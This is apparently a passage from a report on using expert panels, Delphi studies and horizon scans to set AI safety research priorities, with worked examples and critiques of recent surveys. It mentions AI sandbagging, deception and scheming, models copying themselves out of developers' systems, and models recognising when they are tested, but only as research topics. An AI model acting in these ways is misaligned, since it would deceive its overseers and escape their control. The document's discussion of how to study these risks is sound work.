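Accuracy on one forecast was a better guide to accuracy on the others. One version of the task paid four cents per 100 points, and forecasters could work out its likely effect from the three results they had seen. Forecasters who got this right also did better on the other versions, especially outside the academic group. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope identified a top fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, and this group was 15% more accurate than the academics.

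### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their results on such tests. In Cooke's method, also called the classical model, experts answer the questions the organiser cares about along with *calibration questions*, which are questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they don't.

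For each quantity, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the expert's percentiles fit the true values. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers ten questions, then on average 0.5 true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 4.5 between the 5th and 50th, 4.5 between the 50th and 95th, and 0.5 above the 95th. The score is roughly the probability that such an expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and usually drops anyone whose calibration score is too low.

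Here is an invented panel of three, with a minimum calibration score of 0.05.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.004 |
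| Final weight | 64% | 36% | 0% |

Cleo gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Suppose the organiser asks how likely a sandbagging test is to take more than three years to develop, and Ada says 20%, Ben 40% and Cleo 90%. Weighting the three answers equally gives 50%, while using Cooke's weights gives 27%.

Experts like Cleo are common. *Expert Elicitation* reports that in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, the weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

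Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured the advantage against the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, reduced the prediction error by 29%. Doing the same with performance weights reduced it by 58%. So an organiser could get half the gain without testing anyone, by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

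Critics doubt that the weights deserve so much credit. Testing weights on the same questions used to set them makes them look better than they are, because they partly reward luck on those questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how other researchers responded by calculating the weights from some calibration questions and testing them on the rest. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) left out one question at a time and found that both Cooke's weights and equal weights beat relying on the single best expert, but Cooke's weights no longer clearly beat equal ones.

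Leaving out one question biases the test slightly against the weights, though. Removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight on the question where they deserved more. Splitting the questions in half leaves fewer for setting the weights, which makes the weights less reliable. The dispute is therefore about the size of the benefit, and it gives a funder little reason to expect harm from testing experts.

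A safety funder could write calibration questions from experiments that researchers have finished but not yet published. Finding ten or twenty good questions would take some work, and the weights would apply only to similar questions. Predicting experimental results well is no reason to give an expert more say in how to weigh deaths against economic damage. Weighting also reduces the effective size of the panel. If the three experts above make independent errors of similar size, a 64–36 split between two of them averages out less error than weighting those two equally would.

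### How many people are enough?

A modest panel may be enough for a single set of estimates. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the typical academic missed the true scores by 169 points on average. Averaging five academics' forecasts reduced the error to 114 points, averaging 20 reduced it to 99, and averaging all 208 reduced it only to 93.

Ranking a long list takes more people, because many items have similar scores and a few votes can change their order. Yoshida and colleagues studied how many more, using a CHNRI exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size, from 15 to 90 scorers, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's.

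| Scorers in the sample | Ideas shared with the full group's top 20 (median) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Chance alone would give about two. With 45 scorers, the ranking of all 205 ideas also reached a correlation of 0.95 with the full group's ranking. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts were enough for a reproducible list. Organisers have since used such results as a rule of thumb. For example, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* cites a threshold of 40 to support a ranking by 42 scorers.

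The figure comes from one exercise, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the test for a stable list (15 shared ideas out of 20) was arbitrary. Even with 90 scorers, about four of the top 20 places changed from sample to sample, so a funder shouldn't give much weight to whether an idea came 18th or 23rd.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, because resampling cannot reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares. The required panel size therefore depends on how correlated the members' errors are.

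Recruiting a few experts from a second community can help more than recruiting hundreds from the first. Suppose all experts are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a community and 0.1 between communities. By the formula for shared error, five experts from each of two communities are equivalent to 3.7 independent experts, while 500 from a single community are equivalent to only 3.3. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the second community knows much less about the subject.

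### When researchers rate their own field

Researchers have a reason to favour their own field, since a high ranking may bring them grants, students and jobs. They may also sincerely believe it deserves a high ranking, because people often choose a field they think matters and tend to leave if they decide it is hopeless.

If each expert rates only their own area, nobody has to judge unfamiliar work, but every score comes from the people with the largest stake in it. Different people also rate different areas, so a field can rise in the ranking because its members score generously.

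In this invented example, 20 panellists score fields X and Y on a five-point scale. Without favouritism, they would all give X 3.2 and Y 3.6. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each panellist adds one point to their own field's score.

| Who rates what | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates both, 10 panellists from each field | 3.7 | 4.1 | Y |
| Everyone rates both, 15 from X and 5 from Y | 3.95 | 3.85 | X |
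| Each rates only their own field | 4.2 | 4.6 | Y |
| Each rates only their own field, and Y's members add just 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | X |
| Each rates only the other field | 3.2 | 3.6 | Y |

Having everyone rate everything favors the larger field because it has more raters, while having people rate only their own field favors the one whose members overstate its importance more.

In their review of the first 50 uses of the CHNRI method, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) argue that using many scorers prevents any one participant from having a decisive influence on the ranking. But 30 scorers from the same field could still skew the ranking in that field's favor. The CHNRI method also lets scorers leave a question blank if they don't know enough. This avoids uninformed guesses, but it may give self-interested scorers more influence, because the people who feel informed about an obscure idea are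 often those who work on it.

Barring people from rating their own field removes the direct conflict of interest but loses the judgement of those who know it best. An organiser can still use their knowledge by having them write a short case for their area, including its failures, and answer factual questions about it before people from other fields score it. The organiser can also ask every panellist to divide 100 points among all the areas, so that giving more to one leaves less for the others. Panellists can still give most of their points to their own field, so the organiser should balance the number of panellists from each field.

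The funder can easily calculate the ranking twice, with and without panellists' ratings of their own fields. If an area drops sharply when those ratings are left out, its specialists either are biased towards it or know something the others don't. The funder can ask them for their evidence before deciding which explanation is right. If part of the question is a forecast, scoring the answers later gives specialists a reason to be candid, though a large grant today may matter more to them than a bad score in three years.

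### Who else has a claim to be heard?

An organiser can choose panellists for factual questions by their accuracy, but needs another reason for choosing who makes the value judgements. One good reason is that they will live with the consequences. Specialists have no special authority on how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against frequent harm to people with little money or power.

Where panellists live can affect which priorities they choose. In the newborn health exercise, scorers based in high-income countries and those based in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas, while researchers and other participants shared 10. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since two random groups of that size would also differ, but Yoshida and colleagues think location had a considerable effect. A safety panel drawn entirely from California and London could overlook harms that are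 more pressing elsewhere.

Recruitment rules can unintentionally exclude people. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* describes an exercise on low- and middle-income countries. The organisers invited members of a global health society, who had qualified by being lead or senior authors in leading international journals. Publishing there is reasonable evidence of expertise, but the rule would have excluded a nurse who ran a Covid ward and never published.

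Members of the public seem poorly suited to estimating tiny probabilities. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that people in the XPT's public survey gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. A funder would do better to ask the public which harms matter most and how to weigh the criteria. In *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan*, the organisers set the criteria weights before experts generated and ranked research questions. A funder could follow this order and have a public panel set the weights, provided that the organiser commits to using them whatever they turn out to be.

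Critics of the field are harder to recruit. If they think AI safety research has the wrong aims, they may see little point in spending weeks ranking its subfields. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. About half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

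Organisers can pay critics for their time and let them add options to the list before anyone scores it. They can also publish how many people declined and ask them why. If several say the list leaves out the harms they study, the organisers should reopen the list before anyone ranks the options.

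## What have expert panels said about AI safety priorities?

Expert panels have rarely ranked AI safety research. Most Delphi studies of AI forecast how the technology will develop in fields such as healthcare and education. The few large exercises on safety priorities addressed different questions. Experts rated research areas in a 2025 survey, and a Delphi panel rated dangers later that year. Participants at two conferences in Singapore agreed on research agendas without ranking them.

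### The survey of 105 research areas

In May 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published the first field-wide ranking of technical safety research areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and early March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the research areas within them on importance and on how tractable they would be with an extra $10 million over two years. Each area's score, out of 25, is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

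| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
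| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

The sixth-ranked area includes detecting sandbagging. The mathematical theory of how neural networks learn scored lowest, so respondents preferred practical tests to theory. One respondent worried that research in the top-ranked area, predicting new abilities, might also help developers create them. A project with that side effect could score highly on both questions and still do harm.

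Respondents thought some other areas were important but hard. Controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) averaged 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software averaged 4.57 and 3.00, and stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers averaged 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting two to five years, perhaps with government money. That is plausible for security engineering, which is expensive, but they didn't ask respondents what a larger sum would achieve.

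### First place rests on three answers

Funders have better reason to trust the sixth-place ranking of the area on hidden abilities than the ranking of the top area. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the score 18.42, which would have put the area sixth. The area on hidden abilities had 16 ratings for each question, so the same change by one person would have lowered its score by only about half a point. Its raters also agreed more closely than those of any other area in the survey.

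The scoring formula is less of a problem. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would be just as reasonable and would leave the top ten in the same order.

O'Brien and colleagues also published a shortlist of the 15 "most promising" areas, which were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 averaged less than 4 on tractability (3.86 and 3.50). Two other areas met the threshold but were left off the shortlist, including research on AI that can accommodate people with different values.

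Another 29 areas got no score because fewer than three people had rated them on one or both questions. This left five whole categories out of the ranking: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The team had written to 45 more experts in neglected categories, but that didn't fill the gaps. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science. An area's absence from the ranking therefore reflects who answered more than whether the research is worth funding.

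The people who rated an area often had a stake in it. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited lead authors whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, then asked respondents to stick to what they knew. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how generously each group scored its own subject, and the team couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous. They treat it as a strong signal to funders that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, but most researchers would probably rate their own field that highly.

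The survey had only one round, unlike a Delphi study, so respondents never saw each other's reasons. This matters most where they disagreed. Twelve people rated research on AI systems whose safety can be mathematically verified, and their answers were more spread out than random picks from the five options would typically be. Some thought highly of the area and others thought very little of it, so its 45th place and averages of 3.92 and 3.33 don't reflect a shared view that it was a moderately good idea. A second round might have shown whether they disagreed about the research itself or had different projects in mind.

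### The Delphi study of 24 dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a full Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, in full and in summary.

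The list of 24 dangers came from an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each danger they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These five dangers had the highest average severity under business as usual:

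| Danger | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The top five dangers are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The first and third also overlap, since an AI helping someone make a biological weapon could count as either.

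Experts gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. "Catastrophe" covered more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. These thresholds equate one life with $100,000, a thousandth of the value implied by those in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, so a panellist's estimate depends heavily on which kind of harm they picture. Someone thinking about financial losses from cybercrime will reach the threshold long before someone thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match across types of harm. They had raised the financial one from $10 billion after pilot testing because some of the dangers already cost more than that each year.

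The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) They applied this rule only to the questions about who is most exposed to each danger and who is responsible for dealing with it, not to the severity ranking. Experts often agreed that AI users and the general public were highly exposed, and that the main responsibility lay with governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

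The experts' ranking of dangers may depend on the question they were asked. When all of them picked the three dangers that worried them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. Over-reliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for severity. This may be because everyone answered the question about worries, while only people who claimed expertise in a danger rated its severity. The number of severity raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

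Saeri and colleagues recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from participants, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they reached through the first two routes, 163 completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the panelists were specialists without a record of accurate forecasting. Of the panelists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are co-authors. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the data, the analysis or the reporting.

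Several disagreements remained after three rounds, and Saeri and colleagues sort them by what might settle them. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a danger, but it won't settle who should be held responsible, because that depends partly on values, such as how much to blame a company that only rents out computing power. On severity, the experts differed most over the chance of catastrophe, for which there are few past cases. The team describe these as disagreements that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" and suggest trying adversarial collaboration. That may clarify why experts disagree, but the 2023 collaboration on AI risk barely brought its two camps closer together.

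### Why the worst danger may not be the best thing to research

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each danger was or which research would reduce it, and they list this as a limitation. A funder who allocated money based only on severity could waste much of it.

In this invented example, three projects cost the same. The first studies agreements to slow a race that might otherwise lead AI developers to release unsafe systems. The second protects hospital software against AI-assisted attacks. The third builds tools for monitoring AI agents. These tools would catch some unsafe systems and some attacks.

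| Project | Deaths expected from the dangers it targets | Share it would prevent | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements to slow the race | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Protection for hospitals | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Monitoring tools | 1,200 | 0.5% | 6 |

The race is five times as deadly as the attacks, but the project aimed at it does the least good. The project that does the most good isn't aimed at any single danger, so a funder who chooses projects by going down a list of dangers might never consider it.

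The reverse can happen too. If the first project could prevent even 1% of the deaths from the race, it would save ten lives and be the best choice. The Delphi study provides estimates of the size of the dangers, which is an important part of the calculation, but someone still has to estimate what share of the harm a particular project would prevent.

In the Delphi study, experts put the chance of catastrophe from a competitive race at 17% without precautions and 7% with them. For dangerous capabilities, they expected precautions to cut the chance by about the same ten percentage points, from 21.5%. They seem to have thought that precautions would work especially well against a race. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, but that can't explain why the estimate for a race fell just as far from a lower one. However, each expert had to imagine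 what the precautions would be, and many probably thought of laws or treaties, so the result doesn't show that more research would help.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. For a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, a committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted the document from existing reviews and priority lists. They sent the draft to all the participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting.

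The drafters describe their text as a synthesis of points of "broad consensus", but they don't say how much agreement that required, and they don't score or rank the topics. A funder with enough money for five projects can use the document to check for gaps, but not to choose between the topics in it. The process also encourages a long list, because adding a topic harms nobody, while removing one may upset a participant. Everyone started from the same draft, so the committee strongly influenced what they discussed. The silent writing step of the nominal group technique guards against this, but none of the exercises described here used that technique.

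Unlike an anonymous survey, the Consensus lists its contributors by name. They include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government safety institutes, though they took part as individuals. The drafters point out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information although they compete, and they look for topics on which rival AI developers could do the same. A government planning joint research with a rival country may find it more useful to know that experts from both sides accept a topic than to know how it ranks.

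An agreed text can hide the disagreements that a funder most needs to understand. If half the participants in Singapore had thought a topic was hopeless but hadn't minded including it, readers would not know. Sarma and colleagues, writing about forecasts of advanced AI, argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values, and that structured disagreement is more useful to them than consensus.

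A second conference, held on 18 and 19 May 2026, had a steering committee of 14 and participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July. It is organised partly by policy area, such as cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety, and lists the most urgent research in each. Like the earlier report, it does not include scores.

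Some of its most useful advice concerns problems where more research isn't the main need. On child safety and image-based abuse, the drafters consider the science fairly mature and say the main gaps are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder may sometimes do more good by getting companies to use existing methods than by paying for better ones. Surveys that ask experts to rate only research areas can't identify these cases.

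### A Delphi on forecasting research

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used a Delphi study to set priorities for a much narrower field, research on how to forecast AI. Fifteen of the 32 experts they invited took part, first answering four open questions, including which questions researchers should prioritise and which topics they were neglecting. The organisers merged the answers and sent them back for comments, and 12 experts then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

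This exercise combines some advantages of the later ones. The experts supplied the list themselves, unlike those in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and they rated how feasible the work was, which Saeri and colleagues' panel did not. But they rated the items only once, so although they could respond to each other's ideas, they could not change a rating after seeing the group's scores. The ratings also came from few people, at most 11 for any question.

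The panel rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with an average of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decisions, at 4.54. Both proved to be lasting problems, since Sarma and colleagues were still asking for solutions six years later.

The panel's views on methods seem to have had less influence. On average, it rated the importance of forecasting tournaments at 2.99 and calibration training at 2.79, well below the average for all methods (3.64). Yet the field's best-known projects since then include a large tournament in 2022 and a standing panel of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Nobody has measured what the same money would have achieved with the methods the panel preferred, such as combining statistics with expert judgement (4.52), so it is hard to say whether the panel was right.

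### Where do the lists agree?

The Delphi study's five most severe dangers can be compared with the other two lists.

| Danger | 2025 survey of research areas | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Deception tests came 3rd and hidden abilities 6th | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons tests came 2nd and cyber tests 5th | Two policy areas, one for cyber misuse and one for biological and chemical security |
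| Competitive race | Left out, as governance research | Left out, as policy research |
| Concentration of power | Included, but too few ratings to score | No policy area of its own |
| False information | Tools for tracing AI-written text had too few ratings to score | No policy area of its own |

Agreement is strongest on testing AI systems for abilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. AI agents are another shared concern. All the areas on interactions between agents ranked in the survey's top 30, and the 2026 Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks from agents.

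The lists offer a funder almost no guidance on research into the other three dangers. The organisers of the survey and the conferences limited themselves to technical work, and too few people rated the technical areas closest to two of the dangers, so the gap doesn't mean that experts considered such research and rejected it. A funder worried about concentration of power would need to commission another exercise, with more economists and political scientists on the panel.

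The agreement is also weaker evidence because the exercises were not independent. The 2025 Consensus drew on the review that supplied most of O'Brien and colleagues' research areas, and on the catalogue that supplied Saeri and colleagues' dangers. At least ten people named in the Delphi study also contributed to the 2026 Consensus, including one of its lead writers. If the field as a whole is neglecting some danger, all of these lists could easily have left it out.

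### How quickly do the lists age?

O'Brien and colleagues finished their list of research areas in December 2024, but by the time they published it in May 2025, they considered it partly out of date. DeepSeek's R1 and similar systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised new questions about safety. One was how to keep this step-by-step reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it, and the 2026 Consensus named this as a priority a year later.

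The survey also included tests of whether AI can automate AI research, but too few people rated the area for it to get a score. The 2026 Consensus lists measures of this automation among its priorities, along with ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. A funder who treated the 2025 ranking as complete would have overlooked automated AI research as it was becoming urgent.

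Even the ratings of familiar areas may be out of date. In early 2025, respondents thought $10 million would bring real progress in testing for dangerous abilities. The 2026 Consensus reports that some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Better tests are probably more important than they were, but they may also be harder to build, so the old score could be too high or too low.

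Broad headings stay current longer than narrow ones. The 2026 version kept all three main areas of the 2025 Consensus and added a fourth, on preparing society for AI failures and misuse. This had been a subsection in 2025, and the drafters promoted it because incidents had increased. They also gave more attention to models that anyone can download and modify, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. But a heading as broad as "risk assessment" stays current mainly because it covers so much, and it does little to help a funder choose a project.

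Updating a list of priorities every year may not be enough. The Singapore organisers describe the 2025 text on its web page as a living document, and O'Brien and colleagues would like to run a continuously updated survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too late. They recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a new assessment. For example, whenever a new model recognises most of its tests as tests, a funder could ask a panel to re-rate all areas that depend on testing, which would take much less time than rating all 105 areas again.

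### Did the lists move any money?

There is little sign that expert panels have influenced funders, and some of the influence clearly ran the other way. O'Brien and colleagues note that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already given $25 million for tests of AI agents. It had also offered $40 million for research on 21 topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Applications closed in April 2025, a month before the ranking came out. Likewise, the sources for the 2025 Consensus included the research priorities of a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a funder's grants later match an expert list, the experts may have already read the funder's plans.

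Researchers could test whether being on a published shortlist attracts money by comparing areas that only just made the list with areas that only just missed it. The 2025 survey contains one such pair. Methods for controlling untrusted models and research on communication between AI agents both averaged 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, but only the first made the shortlist. One pair can't prove much, so the test would need several lists and a record of grants.

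Researchers will also soon be able to check some of the tractability ratings. The two-year period that respondents considered ends in early 2027, and some areas have probably received $10 million or more by now. The survey asked what would count as progress in each area, so O'Brien and colleagues already have respondents' suggestions for judging it. If highly rated areas made no more progress per dollar than low-rated ones, funders should give such ratings less weight next time.

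## Did research priorities set this way in other fields prove right?

Expert panels in other fields have often picked topics that later became important. But almost nobody has checked whether the topics they rejected became important less often, so a good record is only weak evidence that the panels chose well.

People also mean different things by "right". Suppose a panel in 2026 gives top priority to research on sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities. Ten years later, people might call the panel right because many models turned out to sandbag, because the research produced a detection method that laboratories use, because a second panel independently made the same choice, or because funders paid for the work. Any of these can happen without the others. Models may sandbag often while every detection project fails, and funders may follow a list that a second panel would have rejected.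 A funder should care most about whether the research produced useful results, but most of the evidence is about whether the predicted developments occurred.

### Looking for problems before they are well known

A *horizon scan* is an organised search for little-noticed developments that could matter a great deal. Conservation scientists took up the method after new biofuel policies surprised them. President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels in 2006, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, although they could have foreseen the issue if they had looked.

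*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to a technology that, like AI, can do good and harm. Each of 27 participants from the UK and the US submitted two to five issues. The organisers merged duplicates and circulated the resulting 70 issues without the submitters' names. Participants then privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and likely effect on society.

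Some people score everything high, so the organisers converted each score into standard deviations above or below that person's average. A 600 from someone who averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100 becomes 2, as does an 800 from someone who averages 700 with a standard deviation of 50. Participants could also keep issues that were about to be dropped. Two or three people, usually not specialists in the topic, then investigated each of the 34 shortlisted issues, and everyone met in Cambridge to discuss the issues and score them again privately.

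The final 20 included human genome editing, new forms of gene drive (which spread a trait through a wild population), yeast that makes illegal drugs, and attacks on the computer systems that laboratories use to make DNA. Wintle and colleagues grouped the issues by how soon they could affect risks to society, so their timing can be roughly checked. They expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and a year later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. They expected adaptable technologies for fighting new pandemics to matter only after more than ten years, but Covid vaccines built on such technologies reached patients in December 2020, about three years after the scan came out. The panel chose an important issue but badly misjudged its timing, and a funder who relied on that timing would have started too late.

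*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp et al., 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from 13 countries. Their 20 issues included the regulation of genomic data, malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain, crops for a changing climate, and gene drives in agriculture. The second scan is a poor test of whether another panel would agree with the first, because some of the same people ran both. Scans also favour novelty, so an issue that the first panel was right about may be too familiar for the second to choose.

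In nanotechnology, some experts attached deadlines to their priorities. *Safe handling of nanotechnology* (Maynard, Aitken and colleagues, 2006) named five challenges, including instruments for measuring exposure in air and water, due within 3 to 10 years, and research programmes focused on risk, due within 12 months. It was a joint commentary by 14 scientists, not a scored panel. But the organiser of a panel could set deadlines too, so that anyone could check later whether the work was done.

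### The conservation scan ten years later

Sutherland's group has run a conservation scan every year since 2009, so its early choices can now be checked. The 2009 list included microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices as sensors. When the group reviewed the list's 15 issues ten years later, five had become major global issues and six more had grown in importance, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. The other four had not, including a predicted change in denitrifying bacteria, which return nitrogen from the soil to the air.

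The 11 out of 15 result is weak evidence that the panel chose well, because the organisers were reviewing their own work and "grew in importance" is an easy standard to meet. Many environmental problems got worse between 2009 and 2019, and scientists published more about most of them. If the same share of the rejected issues also grew in importance, the panel showed no skill in choosing.

Later look-backs are less systematic. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, discusses six issues from the 2016 scan without saying why they were chosen. One was artificial superintelligence, which it says has developed rapidly. Another was the danger that melting ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 banned such fishing for at least 16 years.

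The Arctic case shows why counting how many of the predicted problems occurred is a poor way to score warnings. The problem never occurred, but the warning was still useful if it helped to bring about the ban, which diplomats might have agreed to anyway. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine whether a scan affected what happened to an issue.

A funder also shouldn't read a horizon scan as a ranking of what most needs research. In the 2026 scan, the organisers normally dropped any issue that more than 55% of participants had heard of. They excluded six submissions on cuts to research and aid funding because the cuts were already happening. An AI safety panel with the same rules would probably reject deceptive models and cyberattacks as too familiar.

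Scans are at least cheap, so even a modest chance of spotting a neglected problem early may justify the cost. Sutherland and Ockendon say theirs had a budget of £9,000 a year.

### Japan's record since 1971

Japan has the longest record of national Delphi forecasts. Its government has surveyed experts about future technology about every five years since 1971, usually looking 30 years ahead. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Panellists answered two rounds of questions about how important each topic was and when it would become reality.

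*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. Twelve expert panels, which the organisers had set up for the ninth survey, sorted the topics into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". Most of the 70% were "partially realized". *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey.

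| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The judges could be very lenient about partial success. At the end of 2009, they rated a 1992 topic, that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, as partly realised. They gave the same rating to clarifying the neurobiological basis of human emotion, though a stricter judge could have marked both as failures.

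The topics in Japan's surveys became harder, so the decline in full successes from 28% to 10% doesn't show that the experts became worse at forecasting. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realized relatively soon, but only 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, and judges find it hard to say when use has become widespread.

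The same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) examined 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found about 70% fully or partly realised. Researchers looked first for press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts. This is better than asking a panel for its impression, because outsiders can check a press release. But people with experience of such forecasting still made the final decisions.

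Even a strict count would not measure how accurate the forecasts were. A topic expected in 2015 counts as unrealised in 2009, even though the forecast may still prove right, while a topic expected in 1985 counts as a success even if it arrived 20 years late. Yokoo explains that the judges did not compare expected and actual dates because it is often difficult to say exactly when a topic was achieved.

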